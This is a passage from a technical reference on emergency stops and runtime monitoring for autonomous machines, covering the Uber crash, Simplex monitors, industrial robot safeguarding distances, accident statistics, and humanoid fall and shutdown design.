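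The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

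Uber later put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system would probably have detected the driver looking at the phone. It wouldn't have helped the test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle, because it tracks where someone is looking, not whether they understand that they need to act.

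### Using a simple monitor to switch to a backup

The Volvo braking system that Uber turned off resembles runtime assurance, a general method in which a monitor checks a machine while it runs and intervenes if necessary. In the best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally operates the machine, but engineers don't rely on it for safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the other parts: a monitor that detects imminent violations of preset limits, a backup controller that always has a safe response ready, and a switch between the two controllers.

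The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) explains this with two sets of states. The safe region contains every state within the machine's operating limits that is free of outcomes such as collisions. The smaller recovery region contains the states from which the backup can always regain control while keeping the machine in the safe region. If the monitor waits until the machine has left the recovery region, the backup may be unable to prevent an accident.

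For example, suppose a warehouse vehicle travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle moves 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch to braking as soon as it detects less than 1.2 metres of clear floor ahead. If the limit were 1 metre, the monitor might let the vehicle continue at 1.05 metres and not check again until 0.85 metres, when the vehicle no longer has room to stop.

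The method is attractive because this arithmetic is easy to check. Engineers can verify a short braking rule far more thoroughly than a neural network that plans routes. They can also sometimes avoid proving in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

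A proof of this kind holds only under its assumptions. The 1.2-metre rule assumes that obstacles stand still. If a person walks towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, the monitor has to trigger the stop from nearly 3 metres away. The rule also assumes that the sensor detects the obstacle, but a laser scanner at ankle height will miss a ladder sticking out from a shelf above its beam. *Certified Control* treats the monitor as trustworthy only if its check is sufficient to ensure safety. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

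A monitor can share a fault with the controller it checks, as duplicated steering computers can. If a monitor in Tempe had used the same classifications as Uber's driving software, it would have made the same wrong prediction. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours using different algorithms or sensors over duplicating the same ones. A separate sensor can still be wrong, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a faulty reading triggered an automatic function that pushed the nose down.

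### How likely harm must be before stopping

A monitor rarely knows for certain that there is danger, so the designer has to choose how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that carrying on will cause harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *F* the cost of a false stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pH*. If stopping always prevents the harm, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because the stop is wasted only when there was no danger. Stopping is the better choice when

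*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*)

If an unnecessary stop costs a warehouse $20 in lost time and a collision costs $200,000, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. On a freeway, sudden braking might cause a crash behind the car. If that puts the average cost of a false stop at $10,000 and a collision still costs $200,000, the threshold is nearly 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and people disagree about how to price an injury, but any threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a false stop and the cost of a collision.

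A late stop may only reduce the harm, not prevent it. If it removes a share *s* of the harm, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *sH*). On the freeway, with *s* at 20%, the car should brake only if the chance of a collision is above 20%. Waiting another second may give the monitor better evidence, but it can still do more harm than good because it lowers *s*. Uber's rule in effect set *s* to zero for any collision that braking couldn't entirely prevent, even though hitting someone more slowly does less damage.

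### Why people ignore alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 1 decision in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million decisions:

- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and it flags about 10,000 of them.

So only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. If alarms are independent, a supervisor has a 37% chance of answering 100 in a row without meeting a real one, after which ignoring the next will seem sensible.

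A 1% chance of a collision is about 100 times the threshold for stopping, so the warehouse robot should stop at every alarm. After many false alarms, a supervisor probably won't stop it every time, but an automatic stop still will.

The designer could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose it then catches only 90% of the dangers but cuts false flags to 0.01%, so that about 1 alarm in 12 is real. If every alarm stops the robot automatically, the warehouse costs put the sensitive setting at about $400,000 per 10 million decisions and the less sensitive one at about $2 million, because it misses ten dangers instead of one. If the alarms go to a supervisor who ignores half of the sensitive setting's alarms because they are so frequent, that setting costs about $10 million. The less sensitive setting is then better, provided the supervisor responds to all of its alarms.

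On the freeway, an alarm with a 1% chance of being real doesn't justify braking hard. The car could require a second sensor to agree. If the two sensors are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, about 91% of their joint alarms are real, though the pair now misses 2% of the dangers. If low sun or spray causes the second sensor to repeat 10% of the first one's false alarms, only about 9% of joint alarms are real, which is still above the 5% threshold but leaves much less room for error.

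For industrial plants, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A person can take charge of the shutdown if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Even where a monitor handles the fast dangers, a person still needs a stop button for dangers the monitor doesn't measure.

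## Stopping robot arms in factories

Most industrial robot arms work behind a fence, and nobody needs to be inside it while they run. People get hurt when they go inside, often to clear a jam or fix a sensor, and the arm moves while they are within its reach. A stop button is one of several protections against this.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a popular history of early accidents, one is for robot manufacturers and the other covers complete installations, which specialists called integrators assemble. ISO revised both in 2025. OSHA's manual describes the layers in detail but follows the US version of the previous edition, so anyone designing a new installation should check the manual's figures against the current edition.

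### What each layer stops and what it leaves live

| Layer | What it stops | What can stay live |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and interlocked gate | People walking in, and the arm's automatic motion if the gate opens | The controller, and neighbouring machines not wired to the gate |
| Light curtain or scanner | Automatic motion when someone enters | The same, plus any part the gripper has already thrown |
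| Enabling switch | Motion in manual mode when the technician lets go or squeezes hard | Power to the arm, and machines not wired to the switch |
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions of the installation | The electrical supply to the control cabinet, and stored energy |
| Lockout | Every energy source that workers have isolated | Stored energy that nobody has released |

The interlock on the gate of a robot's fenced area, or cell, is a switch that triggers a protective stop when the gate opens. It detects only whether the gate is open, so if a worker steps inside and a colleague shuts the gate behind him, the switch gives the same signal as when the cell is empty. The reset button should therefore be outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell.

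A light curtain across an opening likewise detects someone passing through but not someone already past it, while a scanner covering the floor detects a person for as long as they stand in its zone. Integrators may also mute a curtain, deactivating it during part of the robot's cycle, for example to let a pallet through. A person walking in beside the pallet may then go undetected. People can also crawl under a detection zone. *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, limits the height of the zone's lower edge to 200 mm above the floor, or 300 mm if a risk assessment shows this is enough.

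The enabling switch is for technicians who have to be inside the robot's cell while the arm has power. It is usually on the teach pendant, the handheld controller for programming the arm, and has three positions. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops it, because a frightened person may do either. In manual mode the arm may move at no more than 250 mm a second. If it takes half a second to stop, it can travel up to 12.5 cm, enough to trap a nearby hand. The switch also depends on its holder's reactions, so a second technician in the cell needs her own.

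Anyone who finds the emergency stop button pressed can reset it, perhaps without knowing that a colleague pressed it before climbing in.

Lockout prevents this. The workers shut the machine down and switch off each energy source at its isolating switch or valve. Each worker attaches a personal padlock and keeps the key. They then release or block stored energy, for instance by venting compressed air and propping up a raised arm, and try to start the machine to check that it will not run. Nobody can restart it until every worker has removed their padlock. But workers cannot watch a fault happen on a machine without power, so some troubleshooting has to rely on manual mode and the enabling switch instead.

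### How far away the sensor has to be

A light curtain right beside the arm would detect a person too late. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate the separation distance, the minimum gap between the sensor's boundary and the nearest point the hazard can reach. ISO (2024) published the current edition in November of that year. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the basic formula:

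*S* = *KT* + *D* + *Z*

*K* is the person's speed, set at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a moving hand or arm. *T* is the total stopping time, including the sensor's and controller's response times. *D* is how far someone can reach past the boundary before the sensor detects them, and *Z* covers measurement errors and similar uncertainties.

If the total stopping time is 0.5 seconds, a person walking towards the arm covers 0.8 metres before it stops. Adding the reach allowance can more than double that distance. The table is based on a DGUV example with a 3D sensor mounted above a robot, but uses a stopping time of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3. It keeps DGUV's other assumptions: 50 mm for errors in locating the person, plus the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects.

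| Smallest object reliably detected | Walking | Reach | Uncertainties | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 800 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 1,293 mm |
| 70 mm | 800 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,770 mm |
| 200 mm | 800 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,900 mm |

The first sensor can detect an upper arm, so the allowance only has to cover a forearm and outstretched hand. The other two may miss an arm, so the allowance must cover its full length. Replacing a 70 mm sensor with a 55 mm one therefore brings the boundary almost half a metre closer to the robot. Someone may bend over a horizontal zone near the floor with an arm outstretched, so the allowance there can be 1,200 mm. With the same stopping time, the distance is then 2 metres before adding any uncertainties.

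Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 cm to the required distance. Pilz says that *T* should be the highest of ten readings, because an average would leave the boundary too close about half the time. Stopping time also increases as brakes wear. If an arm that used to stop in 0.5 seconds now takes 0.7, the boundary is 32 cm too close. OSHA advises users to recheck stopping performance and distances periodically.

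The formula doesn't cover people who are running. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in half a second, which is more than the distance in the first row of the table. The ISO standard also excludes ejected material and parts that fall under gravity, so a cell that might throw a casting needs a solid guard as well as a sensor.

### Recalculating the distance as the arm moves

A fixed boundary has to be based on the arm's top speed. Speed and separation monitoring uses the arm's actual speed instead, so the arm can work quickly when nobody is near and slow down as someone approaches.

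The calculation has to include the distance the arm itself travels towards the person. Pilz adds a term for this when the direction of the person's approach isn't exactly known. For an arm that holds a constant speed until it brakes, the term is the same as the stopping distance in the first section of this reference, *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). So

*S* = *KT* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *D* + *Z*

where *v* is the arm's speed, *t* the response time before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. In the illustration below, *t* is 0.1 seconds, *a* is 5 m/s², and reach and uncertainties together come to 0.97 metres.

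| Arm speed | Total stopping time | Person walks | Arm travels | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.38 m | 1.99 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.20 m | 1.65 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.08 m | 1.37 m |

Many times a second, the controller measures the distance to the nearest person and compares it with the separation required at the arm's current speed. As the distance shrinks, the controller slows the arm, which reduces the required separation. If the person keeps coming, it stops the arm. In this example, a person 1.5 metres away can work safely near an arm moving at 0.5 m/s but not at 1 m/s. Slowing the arm below 0.5 m/s reduces the required separation only slightly, because reach and uncertainties account for most of it.

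The arm usually stops with its power on, which OSHA describes as a category 2 stop, while a safety function checks that it stays still. It may restart automatically once the sensors detect nobody in the space. This saves a walk to the reset button, but a missed detection can now cause a restart as well as a failure to stop. For example, if a worker kneels behind a fixture to pick up a bolt and the sensors no longer detect her, the arm can restart while she is still there. Automatic restart is therefore reasonable only where the sensors cover everywhere a person could be.

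Some robot arms are allowed to touch people. They limit their force and speed to prevent injury, and stop when they detect contact. An arm holding a knife is still dangerous even with these limits. OSHA's manual advises integrators to take the actual tool and workpiece into account when they check contact forces. It also cites industry guidance on preventing or avoiding contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat.

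### What the accident records show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the main US study of deaths. Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", checked each case by hand, and found 41 deaths. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 involved a robot that was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim.

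Of the 41 descriptions, 24 (59%) mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those gave the type of maintenance, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share mentioning maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so the work may not have become more dangerous. Layne considers the maintenance figures lower bounds and thinks his search missed some deaths. Hackaday gives 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015 but doesn't explain the count, so Layne's figure is better to use.

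Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five- or six-year period while the number of robots grew, so the risk per robot probably fell. Calculating it properly would require knowing how many people worked near the robots and for how long.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in employers' reports of severe injuries to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

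*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) breaks down 369 South Korean robot accidents from 2009 to 2019 by what people were doing. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, though mostly not during normal running. Typically, someone was removing debris without having properly stopped the robot, or the robot moved suddenly while someone was dealing with a problem.

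The study attributed 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour. That category includes entering a dangerous area, but also other people operating the robot at random, which the injured worker could hardly have controlled. An accident in which a worker reached into a running machine can also be described as one in which the machine kept running when the worker reached in, which is more useful to an engineer.

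Less serious injuries show a different pattern in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,076 claims. Fixed robots were involved in 87% of them. The robot had power in 49% of the claims and no power in 19%, and the records for the rest don't show whether it did. Strains and falls made up 31% of the claims, and stopping the robot sooner would have prevented few of those. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible, but claims data alone can't separate the effect of the standards from that of better robots or changes in Ohio's factories.

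None of these figures gives a reliable share for unintended restarts. Layne's categories separate maintenance from other work but don't record whether the robot had been running all along or had stopped and started again. OSHA describes one unintended restart in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode, waiting for a signal from that sensor. Once the reflector was clean, the signal came through, and the robot resumed its path and hit him.

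### Would a better stop button have saved them?

A bigger or closer stop button can help prevent deaths like these only if someone who knows about the danger can reach it in time. In the best-known cases, that was seldom true.

On 25 January 1979, a fault in the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan forced Robert Williams, 25, to fetch parts by hand. According to Hackaday, he climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle hit him from behind and killed him instantly. The machine kept working, and Layne reports that nobody found him for 30 minutes. No colleague was watching, and Williams probably didn't see the arm coming. The plant had a tagging procedure for people entering the area, but nobody had taught it to him. The machine was still running when he climbed in, and someone needed to isolate it beforehand.

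In 1981, Kenji Urada was repairing a robot at a Japanese plant. Opening its safety fence would have cut the power, but he climbed over. According to Hackaday, he then activated the arm by accident and it crushed him. His colleagues were close enough to help but didn't know that opening the fence would turn the robot off. This is the strongest case for a better stop, or at least for teaching everyone nearby to use the existing one. But Hackaday says he died within moments, and cutting the power might have left the arm pressing on him.

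In 2025, Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, was working on a machine that washes engine parts at Stellantis's plant in Dundee, Michigan. A robot arm carried parts to and from the machine. According to *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian news report from Novosti that relays the Detroit News's coverage of court papers, two colleagues left for a break, and one returned minutes later to find Adams pinned between the arm and a conveyor. He died in hospital.

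Adams's widow alleges in a lawsuit that someone used a special key to bypass the washing machine's interlock electronically, so that he could work there while the arm wasn't in a safe mode. Her lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. The machine's supplier, Fives Cinetic, responded that the accident wouldn't have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. Two days before the accident, a worker had reported the robot system moving in test mode. A judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the lawsuit, but that doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

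Adams may have been unable to reach any button, since his colleagues were away and the arm was pinning his right shoulder. Pressing one after he was trapped would also have left the arm on him, since the workers who found him called an electrician to lift it. If the allegation is correct, the main failure was not keeping the arm stopped while he worked beside it.

**Ottogi SF, 2026.** The South Korean case is the clearest example of a restart. According to 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, workers at the food company's plant in Goseong were testing how a robot loaded pallets on 21 September when it developed a problem. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and were told to leave the area. A contractor's employee in his forties stayed inside, tidying products on a pallet. Whoever restarted the machine didn't notice him, and it crushed his upper body. He died four days later. Police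 and the labour ministry are still investigating, so the account may change.

In this case, the stop had already worked. The person at the controls could reach every button but believed the area was empty. The man inside might have had a button within reach, but little time to use it. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s covers a metre in about two-thirds of a second.

A deliberate restart can also end in a death. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's account of a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor in March 2018 and asked the operator to run the robots so that he could check the repair. He watched two complete cycles without trouble. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area, and nothing stopped the robot before it struck his head.

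Records of deaths leave out everyone who pressed a stop button in time, so these cases don't show that the buttons are useless. A person outside the fence may well notice a colleague in trouble. But in most of these cases, the worker who needed the button was alone, trapped or unaware of the danger. Isolating the machine before the worker entered would have protected them without anyone having to react quickly.

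### Keeping the arm stopped

At Ottogi SF, the last protection that 설 describes before the restart was an instruction to leave. If the man tidying the pallet had locked the machine off with a personal padlock, he would have had the key in his pocket, and his colleagues would have had to find him before they could start it. Sensors covering the inside of the cell could also block a restart, although stacked pallets might hide someone from them. A siren before the first movement gives a person a few seconds to shout or press a button, but it won't help someone who is already trapped.

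Workers skip lockout partly because it takes so long compared with the job itself. Suppose a robot jams ten times in a shift, each jam takes 20 seconds to clear and each lockout takes four minutes. The crew would spend about three minutes clearing jams and 40 minutes locking and unlocking the machine. OSHA lists pressure to resume production as a source of accidents, along with workers becoming too familiar with the robot. US rules allow alternatives to full lockout for some minor, routine servicing during production if they protect the worker effectively. One example is a gate that opens only with a key taken from the robot's control panel. The robot can't run automatically until the worker returns the key.

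In DGUV's studies of people working around detection zones, some kept an extra distance, while others took the shortest route and accepted triggering the sensor if this lost little production time. DGUV therefore recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard, so that workers have less reason to bypass it. Similarly, if the integrator moves the part of the conveyor that usually jams outside the fence, workers don't have to choose between a 20-second and a four-minute way of clearing a jam.

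## Stopping mobile robots and humanoids that work among people

A fence can keep people out of reach of a robot arm that is bolted in place. A warehouse robot drives past people while they work, and the area it could hit moves with it, so its protective stop has to work wherever it goes.

### How a warehouse robot stops

A typical warehouse robot has a laser scanner near the floor that measures the distance to nearby objects. The controller uses these distances to monitor two zones ahead of the robot. It slows the robot when an object is in the outer zone and triggers a protective stop when one is in the inner zone. The inner zone has to be at least as long as the stopping distance, so it grows with speed. The illustrative figures below assume a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking, and gentler braking when the robot carries a tall load.

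| Speed | Stopping distance, empty (2 m/s²) | Stopping distance, tall load (1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.28 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.80 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.60 m | 2.60 m |

These distances assume the person stands still. Someone walking towards the loaded robot could cover another 3.7 metres while it stops from 2 m/s.

The controller picks a zone from a stored set, using the speed measured at the wheels. It has to switch to a longer zone before the robot speeds up, and to a curved one when the robot turns. Near a corner, a long zone would include the shelving, so the robot has to slow down until a shorter zone is enough.

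Most of these scanners cover only one horizontal plane. According to Automation World, they can miss overhead obstacles, low objects and people who aren't upright. Sonair, which makes an ultrasonic sensor, says its product detects people at any height.

If the scanner misses someone, a bumper triggers the stop on contact. This protects people only at low speed, because the robot has to stop before it fully compresses the bumper. For example, a robot with a bumper that compresses by 5 cm, a response time of 0.05 seconds and braking of 2 m/s² can stop in time only from speeds up to about 0.36 m/s.

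The robot also carries emergency stop buttons. NKK Switches (2026), which makes such buttons, says current guidance requires one on each autonomous mobile robot but lets a risk assessment determine its position. Many designs have a button at each end. The company suggests moving any button that people can reach only by bending, leaning across the load or stepping into the robot's path.

Even a well-placed stop button is hard to use on a moving robot. A person walking at 1.6 m/s can't catch a robot driving away at 2 m/s. A person in front of the robot has to enter the scanner's zone to reach the button, and entering the zone should stop the robot anyway. The button is therefore most useful when the scanner has failed, which is also when the robot is most dangerous to approach.

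A wireless stop lets a worker halt a robot from a distance, but because it depends on a radio link, it needs a heartbeat, a regular signal whose loss stops the robot. The designer must also decide which robots each transmitter stops. If it stops only one, a frightened worker may be holding the wrong transmitter. Stopping every robot in the surrounding area interrupts more work, but the worker doesn't have to read the number on a moving robot first.

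A fleet stop halts every robot in a building with one command. It suits dangers that involve more than one robot, such as a person lost in a robots-only area or a faulty map that sends robots through a walkway. A separate transmitter that each robot's safety controller responds to directly is a more dependable way to send the command than the software that directs the robots' traffic, which could also send it, because a fault in that software may be the reason for the stop.

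### Falling loads and blocked exits

Braking hard can throw the load off the robot. A uniform stack begins to tip when the deceleration exceeds *g* × depth/height, where *g* is 9.8 m/s². For a stack 2 metres tall and 0.4 metres deep, that is about 2 m/s². The stack may slide at a lower deceleration if the platform is slippery. The designer can make every stop gentle, but an empty robot then travels further than necessary. The robot can instead weigh its load and adjust its braking, though a wrong reading could topple the stack or leave the scanner's protective zone too short. After a hard stop, somebody should check the load before restarting, because a box that has shifted may stick out beyond that zone.

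A stopped robot may also block a fire exit or stand under a fire shutter that needs to close. If each robot spends 1% of its time in such places, and the robots' positions are independent, stopping 200 of them together at a random moment has an 87% chance of leaving at least one in the way.

A fire alarm should trigger a different response from the emergency stop button. Control Design advises cutting power at once in a fire, which suits a fixed machine, but mobile robots may first need a few seconds to move away from the exits, with their scanners still working. Some will still stop in the wrong place, so staff need a way to release the brakes and push a robot aside. A robot carrying a heavy pallet may be impossible to push, so it's safer to keep the robots' waiting areas and usual routes away from exits.

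### Why a humanoid has no simple off state

A wheeled warehouse robot stays upright with its power off, but a humanoid generally needs its motors to keep making small corrections to stand, and it falls when they stop.

A rough calculation treats the humanoid as a rigid rod of length *L* = 1.7 metres and mass *m* = 70 kg that tips over from its base. Its centre of mass drops by half its length, which releases

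*E* = *mgL*/2 = 70 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 580 joules

All of this becomes rotation. For a rod turning about one end, the rotational energy is *mL*²*ω*²/6, where *ω* is the rate of rotation. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed of the head, *ωL*, as it lands:

*v* = √(3*gL*) ≈ 7 m/s

That is faster than the 5.8 m/s of an object dropped from the same height. A person nearby has little time to react, because if the rod starts from rest at a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later.

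Unlike the rod, a real humanoid has joints. If its knees fold, it collapses closer to its feet, and friction in the gears absorbs some of the energy. If brakes lock the joints when the power goes off, the robot topples much more like the rod, so the kind of brakes that hold up a factory arm can make a humanoid's fall worse.

There are two main alternatives to cutting the power while the robot stands. The table is based on the assumption that a crouching robot can also topple like a rod, but a rod half as long as the one representing a standing robot.

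| Response | Energy of the fall | Head speed | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power while standing | 580 J | 7 m/s | Nothing |
| Crouch to half height, then cut power | 290 J | 5 m/s | Balance control and motors until the crouch is complete |
| Keep balancing | None, unless control fails | None, unless control fails | Balance control, motors and battery throughout |

Crouching to half its height halves the energy of a robot's fall but reduces the head speed by only 30%, because the speed depends on the square root of the height. It helps more if the robot ends up kneeling or sitting in a position it can hold without power, because then it doesn't fall at all. It may have no such position on a staircase or while carrying a heavy box.

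Keeping the robot balanced, as in the trials by Ding and colleagues, avoids the fall and takes less time than lowering it to the floor. But an emergency stop has to end with the power off, so balancing can only be the first stage. Crouching into a stable position and then cutting the power fits category 1.

Manufacturers can also soften the impact with padding. *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a Mondaq article by a product-liability lawyer, describes foam-padded limbs on Figure AI's third-generation robot. Padding spreads a blow over more time and a larger area, but it doesn't reduce the weight of a falling robot.

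### When the balance controller has failed

Crouching and balancing both rely on the controller that keeps the robot upright. If that controller has frozen or its motion sensor is giving false readings, telling the robot to crouch may make it fall. A backup controller helps if it has its own sensor and can take over quickly enough.

A backup has very little time to take over. Suppose the rod-like humanoid has feet that extend 12 cm in front of its ankles. If it leans forward by more than about 8 degrees, its centre of mass is no longer over its feet, and it can't recover without taking a step. If the ankles go limp at 5 degrees, the backup has about 0.16 seconds, because the robot is already gathering speed. Stepping would allow more time, but it needs clear floor and a more complicated controller. Even a good backup can't hold the robot up if a knee motor has broken or the battery has disconnected.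 *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls as a research trend.

Once the robot is on the floor, cutting the power usually becomes the safest response, because most of the energy of the fall is gone and the main danger comes from limbs that are still moving. A simple tilt sensor with a timer could cut the power without help from the balance controller. It should not do so at the first stumble, because the robot could fall when it would otherwise have recovered. After a shutdown, somebody would have to check that the area is clear before allowing the robot to get up.

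If a standing robot's controller fails and no backup takes over, only distance protects people nearby. They need to be further away than the robot's height plus however far it might stagger before falling.

### Injuries and loss of control

There are many more humanoids than there were a year ago. *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (闫, 2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids in 2025, so the two figures, which cover different periods, may also be based on different definitions.

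Public reports of injuries are few, and most rest on videos from shows. Three cases from 2026 involve robots made by the Chinese company Unitree:

- **February, China.** A G1 humanoid lost its balance in front of a crowd, fell and thrashed, hitting a man in the nose. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* says he appeared to be its operator and had tried to catch it.
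- **March, Shaanxi province.** A robot approached the audience swinging its arms and struck a boy in the face as it spun round, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*, which describes a video.
- **June, Xinjiang.** A G1 in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) cites the newspaper Shanghai Daily for the location and reports that the child wasn't seriously hurt.

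The videos are good evidence that the robots hit people, but they reveal little about why. After the February case, Eren Chen posted that Unitree trains its robots to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. That would explain the thrashing, and Futurism notes that fallen G1s often, but not always, flail in other videos. But Chen's explanation didn't come from an investigation, and he says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot maker.

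Ta Nea gives the G1's weight as about 32 kg, less than half that of the humanoid in the calculation. In all three cases, a moving limb caused the injury, not the weight of a falling robot. A stop that deals only with toppling would not have prevented these injuries.

The most relevant event for shutdown design happened at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that a humanoid fell on its back and thrashed while several engineers tried to restrain it and appeared to struggle to switch it off. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) also describes the thrashing, citing a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest, so the event is fairly well supported. The claim that the robot had first lost its remote link is less well supported. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot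 runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* repeats it and blames a technical malfunction, but names no engineer or manufacturer who confirmed it.

If the link did fail, the robot either had no suitable lost-link action or couldn't carry it out while lying on its back. The staff would then have needed a physical switch they could reach without getting kicked. NKK Switches suggests putting the stop button on a home humanoid behind a hand-opened hatch, so that the button doesn't alarm people or tempt them to press it. But a hatch would be hard to open on a thrashing robot, and it adds a step to a stop that ISO says should take a single action.

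Other events were falls or crashes with no reported injuries. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) describes a Unitree H1 that veered off course at high speed. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the company's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October, and that Unitree didn't reply to questions. These events show that humanoids fall during stunts, but they are weak evidence of how often one falls while carrying boxes.

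Nobody can calculate a reliable injury rate from this record. Shipment figures don't show how many robots are running or for how many hours, and the news seldom covers minor injuries in laboratories. Injuries from wheeled robots are somewhat better documented because employers report severe ones to OSHA.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim, which is disputed, that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

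The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises Gruendel's complaint, which alleges that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot measured more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Gruendel also alleges that employees stood near robots that lacked reliable emergency stops, and that the company dropped work on certifying the emergency stop.

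Figure denies the allegations. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The complaint is one side's account and doesn't prove that any of these events happened. If the case produces test records or incident logs, they would be better evidence than any of the videos.

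### Standards for robots that balance

No existing standard fully covers industrial humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that need active balancing, the one for robot arms doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal-care robots doesn't apply to industry. In his slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM ranks stability as the first safety concern for humanoids and says no current standard fully addresses it.

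ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the industrial gap. The committee draft covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A second part will cover installing them in a workplace. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would put publication around mid-2028. The drafters want to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so the standard may not settle whether a humanoid should crouch or keep balancing.

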